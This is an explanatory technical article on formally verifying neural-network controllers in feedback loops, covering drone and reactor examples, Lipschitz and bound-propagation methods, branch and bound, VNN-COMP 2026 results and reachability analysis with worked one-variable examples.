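# Verifying neural networks in the control loops of drones and nuclear reactors

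## Neural networks in feedback loops: the background

Verifying a neural network that controls a machine means proving mathematically that the machine stays within stated limits from every starting condition in a stated range. Feedback control is much older than computers. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois give an early example, the centrifugal governor, which James Watt adapted to the steam engine in 1788 to hold its speed roughly constant. Researchers began trying neural networks as controllers in the 1960s, according to Everett (2021) in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, and interest grew again once cheap hardware and free software made large networks practical. Neural networks now control small drones and simulated reactors, but verification has lagged behind their use.

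### The loop and its vocabulary

Control engineers call the physical system under control the *plant*, and use the same word for its mathematical model. Examples are a drone's flight dynamics and a reactor core. The plant's *state* is the set of numbers that, together with future commands, determines its future behavior. For a drone, these are position, velocity, tilt and rate of rotation. Sensors supply *measurements*, which are always somewhat noisy and may cover only part of the state. The controller turns the measurements into a *command*, such as a set of motor speeds or a rate of boron injection. The command changes the state, the sensors measure the new state, and the cycle repeats.

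The plant and controller together form the *closed loop*. A textbook summary from Caltech describes the two as strongly coupled, each influencing the other, so an engineer cannot judge the controller in isolation. The *operating point* is the state the controller has to hold, such as a hover at ten metres or a steady power level.

The plant changes continuously, but a digital controller acts at fixed intervals and holds its command constant in between, which is called *sample-and-hold*. In the timing described by Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, the controller reads the state at the start of one period and finishes calculating before the period ends, and the command applies throughout the next. The command in force is therefore always based on a reading between one and two periods old. In their case study, a collision-avoidance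 system for unmanned aircraft, the period is one second and the aircraft flies at 700 feet per second, so it has flown between 700 and 1,400 feet since the reading, which is farther than the 500-foot radius of the collision zone around it.

A plant with a single state variable is enough to show most of what follows:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − f(x(t))

Here x is the distance from an operating point at zero, t counts control periods, and f(x) is the controller's command. The model ignores the calculation delay. With no command, x grows by 20% each period, so a deviation of 1 grows past 6 in ten periods. If the controller applies f(x) = 0.5x, x shrinks by 30% each period, and the same deviation falls to about 0.03 over the same ten periods.

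### What the network computes, and where it sits

A feedforward neural network is a fixed formula with many adjustable numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (biases), and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. The commonest is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually omits this step. Training sets the weights and biases, which then normally stay fixed in operation. A network with two ReLUs can serve as the controller in the example:

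f(x) = 0.5 max(0, x+1) − 0.5 max(0, x−1) − 0.5

Between −1 and 1, the output is exactly 0.5x. Above 1 it stays at 0.5, and below −1 it stays at −0.5. A reader can check this by hand, but could not do the same for a controller with hundreds of ReLUs and a dozen inputs.

Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, distinguish three uses of a neural network in a control system. A *neural controller* turns measurements into commands. A learned plant model replaces equations from physics, predicting the plant's next state from its current state and the command. An estimator infers a quantity that no sensor measures directly. CERN has projects of each general kind, including a controller for cooling towers and an estimator for radiation monitors. A neural controller's errors go straight to the actuators, while errors in a plant model or estimator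 do harm only through a controller that relies on its output.

Fink and colleagues review only feedforward networks, because recurrent ones, which carry memory from one period to the next, are much harder to verify. Some of the most capable drone controllers are recurrent.

### Why engineers want one

Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, give two reasons for using neural networks as controllers. A large enough network can approximate any continuous control law, and evaluating the network takes little computation.

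The second reason matters most where a good controller already exists but runs too slowly. Model predictive control (MPC) is the usual case. In every period, an MPC program searches for the sequence of future commands that minimizes an objective function while respecting the plant's limits. It applies only the first command, then repeats the search. The search can be slow, and its duration varies. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026) gives timings for a pendulum that the controller must swing upright. The search took 114 milliseconds on average but 733 at worst. Because the loop must allow for the worst case, the controller could reliably act only 1.36 times a second. A network that imitated it never needed more than 10.6 milliseconds on a laptop processor, fast enough for about 95 commands a second. In *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025), about a small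 balancing robot, the search took several hundred milliseconds on a desktop computer, while the network took under 0.3 milliseconds on the robot itself.

The gain is not always so large. *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (2026) reports a reduction from 7.2 to 5.3 microseconds for a power-electronics controller that was already fast. Sometimes the constraint is memory rather than time. Clavière and colleagues studied a collision-avoidance system that needed over 2 gigabytes of lookup tables. The 45 small networks that replaced the tables take up about 3 megabytes.

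Copying an existing controller in this way is called *behaviour cloning*. Engineers record many states and the command the expert controller chose in each, then adjust the network's weights until its commands match the expert's. The robot's builders used 3.5 million of these pairs. In *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) began with about 80,000, from simulations of a pressurized water reactor controlled by an MPC expert.

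*Reinforcement learning* needs no expert. The network controls a simulated plant, a reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the score. This suits plants that have no good controller to copy, or whose dynamics are easier to simulate than to write in a form that an optimizer can handle in real time. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) combined the two methods. They used reinforcement learning to train 1,000 networks, each on a different simulated quadrotor, and then trained one recurrent network of 2,084 parameters to imitate them all. Neither method aims directly at safety. Cloning minimizes the average difference from the expert and reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so a network trained either way can do well on average and still fail disastrously in rare cases.

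### Why feedback changes the safety question

A neural controller's wrong command affects its later inputs, because the command moves the plant and the next measurement is taken from the plant's new state. This doesn't happen when a network mislabels one photograph in a series, since the label has no effect on the next photograph. If the example controller's command is always too large by 0.03, the error pushes x to −0.1 and holds it there, an offset more than three times as large as the error in the command.

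Worse can happen outside the range of the training data. Suppose the expert's law was 0.5x everywhere, but the demonstrations all lay between −1 and 1. The two-ReLU network matches them with zero imitation error. If a gust then pushes x to 2.6, the expert would reduce it to 1.82 in one period. The network's command stays at 0.5, so x goes to 2.62, then 2.64, and never returns. The network would have brought x back from 2.4, but slowly.

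Engineers call this build-up *compounding error*, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces reports of it back to 1988. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that it can be severe even when the plant damps out disturbances by itself and the expert is smooth and predictable. In some such cases, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in operation that are exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than the best achievable error on the expert's data. If the plant may be unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case.

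These are worst cases, though, and they assume a learning algorithm that is not given the plant's dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain behaviour cloning works, with limited compounding of errors, when the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states. Engineers who have a simulator can also query the expert for the action it would take in the states the network reaches. Beja-Battais and colleagues did this, adding 100 trajectories of 48 hours each.

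All four of their networks differed from the expert's commands by less than 1% on average, but over 1,000 simulated two-day runs, between 2% and 8% of the runs broke the limit on how unevenly power may be distributed in the core. The network closest to the expert, with an average difference of 0.68%, broke the limit in 4.7% of runs, while one with a difference of 0.78% did so in only 2.2%. They conclude that "feasibility is not a byproduct of accuracy," where feasibility means keeping within the limits.

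### A drone and a reactor

Once a quadrotor tilts, its thrust pushes it sideways, and it keeps accelerating until the controller corrects the tilt. It is also light (Eschmann and colleagues flew machines from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms), so gusts and knocks move it quickly and the controller has to respond quickly. *REFLEX* (2026) cites one network that runs 500 times a second on the Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone, and another that runs 650 times a second on a standard flight-control board. Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, replaced the whole chain of conventional controllers in PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, with a single network. PX4's *Neural Network Control* page lists two such modules and marks both as experimental. If the controller fails in the air, there is little to fall back on, because switching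 off the motors makes the drone crash.

A power reactor in normal operation adjusts its output to grid demand over minutes and hours, which is called load-following. In most designs, hotter fuel and water weaken the chain reaction, so a rise in power partly corrects itself. A protection system independent of the normal controller can also stop the chain reaction by driving neutron-absorbing rods into the core. Control is still difficult. In the model that Beja-Battais and colleagues used, some variables change about a hundred times faster than others, and a command can have effects that show up only hours later. Researchers have studied neural control of reactors since at least the 1990s, according to *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025), which adds that a reactor controller should be judged by the physical effects of its actions over time,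 however plausible each action looks. A proof about one second of drone flight may have to cover 500 commands, while a proof about load-following has to cover days, with fast and slow variables in the same calculation.

### Testing and proof

Every serious project tests its controller by running it many times, in simulation and then on the machine. This finds many faults but cannot cover every case. An engineer who tries a thousand starting values of x between −2.4 and 2.4 will see the example loop recover every time, and will not learn that it fails beyond 2.5. A wider search would soon find the boundary, because the example has only one variable. The reactor model has 22 state variables, and a grid of only ten values for each would need 10²² runs.

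It is also hard to show by testing that failures are rare enough. Clavière and colleagues quote a typical aeronautical requirement that the probability of a catastrophic failure be below one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Testers can steer their search towards failures instead of testing points on a grid. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) reviews algorithms that do this while treating the system as a black box. This kind of search, called falsification, can show that a system is unsafe, but as Clavière and colleagues point out, finding no failures does not show that the system is safe.

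A proof covers every starting state in a set at once. The engineer writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what must hold and for which inputs, and gives it to a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a verifier that answers "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Unknown" is common enough to matter, because verifiers use approximations that err on the safe side and may be too coarse to settle the question in the time allowed. The main obstacle is network size. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit for one family of closed-loop proofs at hundreds of neurons, and notes that statistical methods handle larger networks but guarantee less. A proof also applies only to the engineer's model of the plant.

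Writing the specification is work in itself. A set of training examples says what the network should do at those points and is silent about the points between them. Fink and colleagues separate functional requirements ("the temperature should stabilize around 30°C") from safety requirements ("the temperature must never go above 60°C"), and report that control engineers, safety engineers and verification specialists often misunderstand one another when they try to make either precise. For neural controllers most specifications concern one of three properties:

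- *Sensitivity* is how much the command changes for a given change in the measurement. It belongs to the network alone. In the example the slope of f never exceeds 0.5, so a measurement error of 0.1 shifts the command by at most 0.05.
- *Safety over a fixed time* means that from every allowed start the state keeps out of a forbidden region for a stated number of periods. One might ask whether x, starting anywhere between −1 and 1, stays between −1.5 and 1.5 for the next 20.
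- *Stability* means that states which start near the operating point stay near it, with no time limit. *Asymptotic stability* means that they also return to it.

Proving one of these properties does not prove the others. A controller that always outputs zero has no sensitivity to its input, but in the example it lets x grow without limit. In plants with more than one state variable, the state of an asymptotically stable loop can still pass through a forbidden region before returning to equilibrium.

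## How much a network's output can change, and how that is bounded

Measurements are noisy, so engineers want a limit on how much the network's command can change when a measurement changes slightly. Such a limit is easier to prove than any property of the control loop, but it guarantees less about the loop than one might expect.

### Two definitions of robustness

Researchers use many notions of robustness, some of them never written down, as Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, point out. Two of them suit control. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, state them for a network f, a reference input x* and a small distance ε:

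- *Standard robustness*: if ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖ ≤ δ.
- *Lipschitz robustness*: if ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖ ≤ L‖x − x*‖.

The double bars stand for the size of a vector, and the engineer chooses δ and L. Standard robustness allows any input within ε of x* to shift the output by up to δ, however close the input is to x*. Under Lipschitz robustness, the permitted shift shrinks in proportion to the input's distance from x*.

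Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness. If x is within ε of x*, the output changes by at most Lε, so standard robustness holds with δ = Lε. Standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness, and the difference matters in a feedback loop. Suppose a controller's command f(x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.05 at x = 0.001 and stays at 0.05 for larger x, with f(−x) = −f(x). Around zero, this controller meets the same standard robustness requirement as the two-ReLU network of the running example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, but its slope near zero is 50. In the plant x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − f(x(t)), a deviation of 0.001 becomes 0.0012 − 0.05, or about −0.049, and x then jumps around between −0.05 and 0.05 without settling. Requiring Lipschitz robustness with L = 0.5 would have ruled out this controller.

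Both definitions concern one reference input, so checking them at every training point still gives no guarantee between the points. The *Lipschitz constant* of a network applies to all inputs. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the smallest L for which the inequality holds for every pair of inputs. It is therefore the steepest rate at which the output can change anywhere. For the two-ReLU network it is 0.5. Engineers who know this constant can bound the effect of any measurement error at any input without running a verifier again. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) calls this certification, to distinguish it from verification.

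With several inputs, the constant L also depends on their units. In the gliding-drone study, the pitch angle spans 0.86 radians and the horizontal position spans about 41. A change of 0.1 is more than a tenth of the pitch range but about a four-hundredth of the position range. Unless the engineer rescales the inputs first, a single ε or L treats the two changes as equal.

### From sensitivity to loop gain

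The *gain* of a component is the largest ratio of its output signal's size to its input signal's size. If a controller f has Lipschitz constant L and f(0) = 0, then |f(x)| ≤ L|x|, so its gain is at most L. Fazlyab and colleagues give this as a reason to estimate L tightly, since control theory can combine the controller's gain with the plant's gain from command to state.

The *small-gain theorem*, which dates from the 1960s, guarantees that a bounded disturbance entering the loop causes only a bounded response if the product of the two gains, called the loop gain, is below 1. This is because the disturbance shrinks each time it goes round. With a loop gain of 0.5, a disturbance of 1 comes back as at most 0.5, then 0.25, and the total never exceeds 2.

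This works well for a plant that settles by itself. For example, in x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) − f(x(t)), a deviation shrinks by 20% each period if the controller does nothing. A constant command of 1 pushes x toward −5, and no other command signal of that size pushes it farther from zero, so the plant's gain is 5. Any controller with L below 0.2 is then safe. The theorem is conservative because it doesn't use the sign of the command. A linear controller f(x) = sx would be safe for any s between −0.2 and 1.8.

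The running example has 1.2 in place of 0.8, and a constant command pushes x away without limit. The plant's gain is infinite, so no value of L, however small, satisfies the theorem. What this loop needs can be worked out directly. Suppose f(0) = 0 and let s be the average slope of f between 0 and x, so that f(x) = sx. Then

x(t+1) = (1.2 − s) x(t)

and x shrinks whenever 1.2 − s lies between −1 and 1, which means whenever s lies between 0.2 and 2.2. If the slope of f stays in that range everywhere, so does every average slope, and the state shrinks at every step.

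A Lipschitz bound limits how strongly the controller can react, but an unstable plant also needs a controller that reacts strongly enough and in the right direction. A bound of L = 1 allows slopes from −1 to 1. That includes f = 0, under which x grows by 20% a step, and f(x) = −x, which pushes the wrong way and multiplies x by 2.2 a step.

Lower sensitivity can even increase the effect of sensor noise. If each measurement can be wrong by up to 0.1 and the controller is f(x) = sx, the errors can keep x as far from zero as 0.1s/(1 − |1.2 − s|).

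| Slope s | Factor on x each period | Largest lasting offset from measurement errors of up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | x grows without limit |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.17 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 2.0 | −0.8 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | −1.1 | x grows without limit |

The controller with slope 0.3 passes on less of each error than the one with slope 1.2, but it corrects so weakly that the errors accumulate.

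The small-gain theorem can still handle the unstable plant after a change of variables. If the controller is written as f(x) = 1.2x + r(x), where r is the difference between the network's output and the linear command 1.2x, the loop becomes x(t+1) = −r(x(t)). The plant is reduced to a one-period delay, which has a gain of 1, so the theorem requires r to have a gain below 1. This puts the slope of f within 1 of 1.2, which is again the range from 0.2 to 2.2. For an unstable plant, the useful quantity is therefore the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the network and a linear controller already known to work.

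The two-ReLU network violates the slope condition beyond x = 1, where its command is constant, but the loop still recovers from x = 2.4. Recovery requires only that the average slope from zero (the command divided by x) stay above 0.2. At x = 2.5 the command is 0.5, so the average slope is exactly 0.2 and the loop no longer recovers.

### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces. Each combination of ReLUs that are on (passing their input through) or off (returning zero) gives one linear formula, and the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope among the pieces that occur. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) notes that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard. Every known exact method can take time that grows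 exponentially with the size of the network, so engineers settle for an upper bound.

The bound that takes the least computation is the product of the layers' spectral norms. The *spectral norm* of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The product is a valid L because a ReLU never moves two inputs further apart. In the two-ReLU network, the first layer sends x to both ReLUs with weight 1, so its norm is √2. The second layer combines their outputs with weights 0.5 and −0.5, so its norm is √0.5. The product is 1, which is twice the true constant.

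The product bound is loose because it multiplies the two layers' maximum effects, which don't occur at the same time. The first layer stretches its input most when both ReLUs rise together, while the second responds most when one rises and the other falls. In a deep network, this error can arise at every layer boundary and multiply, and Fazlyab and colleagues call the resulting bounds trivial.

The product is still easy to control during training. *Spectral normalisation* divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm and multiplies it by a chosen cap, repeating this as the weights change, so that the finished network satisfies the bound by construction. The Neural Lander drone-landing project used it on a learned model of aerodynamic forces. The method's weakness is that the product is a loose bound. If an engineer scales the two-ReLU network down until the product is 0.4, the steepest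 true slope falls to 0.2 and x no longer shrinks at all, although a true slope of 0.4 would have worked well.

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, gives much tighter bounds by using a fact about each ReLU. If a ReLU's input changes by Δz, its output changes by some Δh in the same direction and by no more than Δz, so Δh(Δz − Δh) is never negative. The method gives each ReLU's inequality a weight, adds them up, and searches for weights that prove the smallest possible L. That search is a *semidefinite program*, an optimization problem over matrices that standard software can solve to its global minimum. In the two-ReLU network both inputs change by Δx, and suitable weights give

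0.25 Δx² − Δf² = 0.5 Δh₁(Δx − Δh₁) + 0.5 Δh₂(Δx − Δh₂) + 0.25 (Δx − Δh₁ − Δh₂)²

No term on the right can be negative, so Δf² ≤ 0.25 Δx², which gives L = 0.5. This bound equals the true constant, and a reader can check the proof by multiplying out.

Fazlyab and colleagues report bounds close to the true constant on networks that classify handwritten digits. For extra accuracy, one variant of their method adds inequalities that couple pairs of ReLUs, but these do not always hold. For example, if one ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1 while another's rises from −1 to 0, the inputs change equally but the outputs do not, which violates the coupling inequality. Bounds that rely on these inequalities are therefore not guaranteed to be valid. The version used above, with a single weight per ReLU, is sound.

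The other limitation is how much computation LipSDP needs. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP gives the least conservative bounds of any polynomial-time method, but scales far worse than the product of norms. Xue and colleagues reduced the computation for deep networks by splitting LipSDP's one large matrix constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones, with no loss of accuracy.

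### Bounding the output over a set of inputs

A Lipschitz constant reflects the steepest slope anywhere, including in states that the plant will never visit. Most verifiers check a narrower property, which Fink and colleagues write as a pair of sets, X and Y. The property holds if every input in X produces an output in Y. Engineers can express many requirements in this form. At CERN, they wanted to know whether a cooling-tower controller could ever choose a fan speed in a certain range. They had the verifier try to prove that it could not, so that any counterexample would be an input that led to such a speed.

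For the running example, suppose the actuator accepts commands up to 0.55, and the engineer wants a proof that f(x) stays below that for every x from −2 to 2. The true maximum is 0.5. The network is

f(x) = 0.5 max(0, x+1) − 0.5 max(0, x−1) − 0.5

*Interval bound propagation* pushes a range of values forward through each layer. The input of the first ReLU, x + 1, lies between −1 and 3, so its output lies between 0 and 3. The input of the second lies between −3 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The largest command these ranges permit is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 = 1, so the answer is "unknown". The calculation is sound but treats the two ReLUs as independent. No single x gives both of the outputs used in this bound, because the first ReLU outputs 3 only when x = 2 and the second outputs 0 only when x ≤ 1.

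*Linear bound propagation* preserves the dependence on x by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. The scheme that Li and colleagues describe replaces a ReLU exactly with 0 if its input z is never positive, and exactly with z if z is never negative. If z can range from a negative ℓ to a positive u, the upper line, u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over that range, and the lower line is αz, where α can be any value between 0 and 1.

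For an upper limit on f, the first ReLU needs its upper line, which is 0.75(x + 2). The second enters with a minus sign and needs its lower line, α(x − 1). Together they give

f(x) ≤ 0.375(x + 2) − 0.5α(x − 1) − 0.5

With α = 0 the right-hand side reaches 1 at x = 2, no better than intervals. With α = 0.75 the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.625 everywhere. The "alpha" in alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, refers to these adjustable slopes, which the verifier tunes by gradient methods to tighten its bounds. In a larger network the verifier starts from the output and substitutes such lines layer by layer until only the inputs remain. This takes about as much computation as one gradient calculation in training.

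The bound of 0.625 is still above 0.55, so the answer remains "unknown". The next step is *branch and bound*, which splits the input range and bounds each part separately. On the half from 0 to 2, the first ReLU is always on and needs no approximation. Choosing α = 1 for the second ReLU gives a bound of exactly 0.5. On the half from −2 to 0, the second ReLU is always off, and the bound is 0. Both bounds are below 0.55, so one split proves the property.

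| Method | Upper bound on f(x) for x from −2 to 2 | Is f(x) < 0.55? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | Unknown |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | 1 | Unknown |
| Linear bounds, best α | 0.625 | Unknown |
| Linear bounds after one split at 0 | 0.5 | Verified |

The same method can prove the lower half of the slope condition, which no Lipschitz bound on f can prove. The engineer checks whether f(x) − 0.2x is positive for every x from 0.5 to 2. Intervals give a lower bound of −0.65, which is too low to prove this. Linear bounds give 0.1, the true minimum, and prove the property without a split.

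Alpha-beta-CROWN first searches for a counterexample. It starts from many inputs and moves each in the direction that brings it closest to a violation, while keeping it within the allowed set. If this fails, the program computes linear bounds in a single pass, and only then starts splitting the input set into pieces. Li and colleagues describe two ways to choose where to split. One halves the widest input range. The other multiplies each range's width by that input's coefficient in the current linear bound and splits the input with the largest product, since it contributes most to the uncertainty. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once. Everett describes a way to reduce the splitting by first running the network on random inputs, then leaving any piece whole if its bounds already lie within the range of outputs seen.

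Splitting input ranges works well for controllers because they often have fewer than a dozen inputs. Halving every range once makes 2ᵈ pieces for d inputs, which is 64 pieces for six inputs but far too many to check for an image with thousands of pixels. For networks that take images, verifiers split on the ReLUs instead, treating a ReLU as on in one branch and off in the other. The "beta" in the tool's name refers to the method that builds these on/off constraints into the linear bounds.

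### Exact solvers and the complexity result

An exact solver handles the ReLUs' on/off choices directly instead of approximating them. With the choices fixed, the network is linear and the question becomes an easy linear program. The two-ReLU network has four combinations, one of which is impossible because x − 1 cannot be positive while x + 1 is negative. Checking the other three is enough to answer any question with linear conditions. A network with 300 ReLUs has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, so a solver has to rule out whole groups of them at once.

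*Marabou* is the best-known solver of this kind for neural networks. It combines a logical search over the choices with linear arithmetic, a technique called satisfiability modulo theories. Other exact methods use a general solver for mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 for off and 1 for on.

*Lipschitz Thinking* recounts the result of Katz and colleagues that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but every known method for finding one or proving that none exists can take exponential time. Everett adds that exact methods are often too slow for networks of reasonable size. Branch and bound can also take exponential time, but many questions that arise in practice need far fewer splits than the worst case.

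Marabou's strength is the range of properties it can check. Kessler and colleagues needed conditions that relate one input to another, such as x₁ ≤ 2x₂, which Marabou can handle but some verifiers cannot. It was less suited to Lipschitz robustness, which compares two outputs of the same network. Marabou could take only one network at a time, so they put two copies into one file. They still could not include the distance between the inputs in the formula, so they checked standard robustness with δ = L/ε instead. This test is weak because Lipschitz robustness implies δ = Lε, and at ε = 0.01 their tolerance is 10,000 times larger than that. Even so, some queries timed out on a controller with 11 hidden neurons. The 2026 version of the standard specification format can now express properties that involve several copies of a network.

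### The networks that verifiers can handle

The best measure of progress is VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organizers run every verifier on hardware of equal cost. An *instance* is one network with one property and a time limit. In 2026, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 instances in the main track. Marabou did not take part that year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 main benchmarks, compared with 24 main benchmarks in 2026.

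Alpha-beta-CROWN won, solving 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and no penalties. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a counterexample, tries linear bounds once, and stops without splitting the problem. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. The proof count is low partly because the designers of some benchmarks had removed the instances that simple linear bounds could prove. On ACAS Xu, an unfiltered benchmark of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, SuperSimple proved 54 properties and the leading tools proved 139, so branch and bound accounts for more than half of the leading tools' proofs there.

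When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, the instances took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per instance, and alpha-beta-CROWN often needed only about two seconds.

| Benchmark | What each instance asks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN | Tools reporting at least one proof |
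|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Is the advice acceptable over a range of encounters? | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 13 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Does a stability condition hold over a band of states of a simulated quadrotor? | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 2 |
| VGG-16 | Does an image keep its label under small pixel changes? | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 4 |
| Vision transformers | Does an image keep its label under small pixel changes? | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 6 |

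The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the organizers can check a counterexample by running the network on it but have no comparable check for a proof. A tool therefore loses points for a wrong proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Elsewhere in the competition, ACT had ten answers marked incorrect and alpha-beta-CROWN had one. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal. Meanwhile, an engineer who needs to rely on a "verified" result can run a second, independently written tool.

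Current verifiers still cannot solve some instances. One difficult set came from six image classifiers trained for provable robustness. Alpha-beta-CROWN timed out after 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of 60,000 test properties of these networks. The competition used 60 properties chosen to span the range of difficulty, and the winner solved 38 of them.

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The VGG-16 instances cover only slight changes to one image, in some cases to a single pixel, and most ReLUs stay on or stay off across such a small set of inputs. The quadrotor network is half a million times smaller, but each instance covers a whole range of flight states. Only two tools proved any of the quadrotor instances within the limit of about half a minute each, and one of those tools came from the team that designed the benchmark. Proofs about controllers usually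 have to cover wide regions like these. In a closed loop, looseness in the bound for one period also enlarges the set of starting states for the next, and Everett identifies this compounding as the central difficulty in going from verifying a network to verifying a loop.

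## Computing every state the loop can reach in a fixed time

To prove that a drone stays clear of a wall for five seconds, a verifier has to follow every allowed starting state through the network and the plant, then back into the network, once per control period. Engineers call this *reachability analysis*. The *reachable set* at a given time contains every state the loop can be in then, from any allowed start. For most neural loops nobody can compute this set exactly, so programs compute an *over-approximation*, or enclosure, which contains the true set and may be larger.

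### One control period, step by step

Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, set out the calculation for a sample-and-hold loop. In each control period, the program does the following:

1. It takes a set that contains every state the loop can be in when the controller reads its sensors.
2. It bounds the network over that set, which gives a set containing every possible command.
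3. It pairs the states with the commands. Since the command stays constant during the period, it can join the plant's differential equation as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero.
4. It solves the differential equation for all the pairs at once. This produces one set for the end of the period and a larger one that covers every moment within it.
5. It drops the command and starts the next period from the end-of-period set.

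The larger sets from step 4 together cover the whole run. If none of them touches the forbidden region, the loop is safe for that length of time. To prove that the loop reaches a goal, the program checks that one of the later sets lies entirely inside the goal region.

The argument is by induction. If the set for one period contains every true state and the calculation loses none, the next set does too. Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that an "unknown" result from such a program gives no information about whether the loop is safe.

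Step 4 needs a solution of the differential equation with a guaranteed error bound. Many tools use a *Taylor model*, which is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes how to build one. For example, the equation might be dx/dτ = −x over 0.1 time units, with x starting at some x₀ between −1 and 1. The first guess is that x stays at x₀. Putting this guess into the right-hand side and integrating from x₀ gives x₀ − x₀τ, and a second round gives x₀ − x₀τ + x₀τ²/2. The program then assumes that this polynomial is wrong by at most 0.001 and runs another round with that error included. The result differs from the polynomial by at most 0.00027, which is within 0.001, so the assumed bound is valid. If the difference could have exceeded 0.001, the program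 would have tried a wider interval.

### Why enclosures grow

Suppose the controller in the running example is f(x) = x, so that

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − x(t) = 0.2 x(t)

If the state starts between −1 and 1, it is between −0.2 and 0.2 one period later. A program that computes the two terms separately gets a much wider range. It bounds 1.2x between −1.2 and 1.2 and the command between −1 and 1, then subtracts one range from the other to get −2.2 to 2.2. A value of 2.2 would require x to be 1 in the first term and −1 in the second.

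Each period starts from the inflated set computed for the previous one, so the error multiplies. After five periods, the computed bound is about 51.5, which is about 160,000 times the true bound of 0.00032, even though the loop is strongly stable.

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, attribute this kind of looseness to methods that apply the most extreme commands at every state, which a real controller would almost never do. An engineer also cannot get tight bounds just by chaining a good network verifier to a good plant simulator. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023), tools that bound each component accurately in isolation give coarse results in a loop because they lose most of the dependencies between inputs and outputs.

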